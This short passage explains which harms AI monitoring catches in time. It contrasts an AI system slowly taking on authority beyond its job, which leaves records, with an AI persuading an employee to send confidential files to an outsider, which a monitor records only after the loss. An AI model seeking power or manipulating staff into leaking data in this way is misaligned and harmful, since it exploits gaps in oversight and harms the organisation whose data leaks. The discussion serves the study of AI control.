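Monitoring works best against harm that leaves a clear record and develops slowly enough for someone to stop it. An AI system that gradually takes on more authority than its job requires will leave months of records, and a monitor that misses the first signs may catch later ones. If a system persuades an employee to send confidential files to an outsider, the monitor may record the whole conversation, but the outsider will already have the files.
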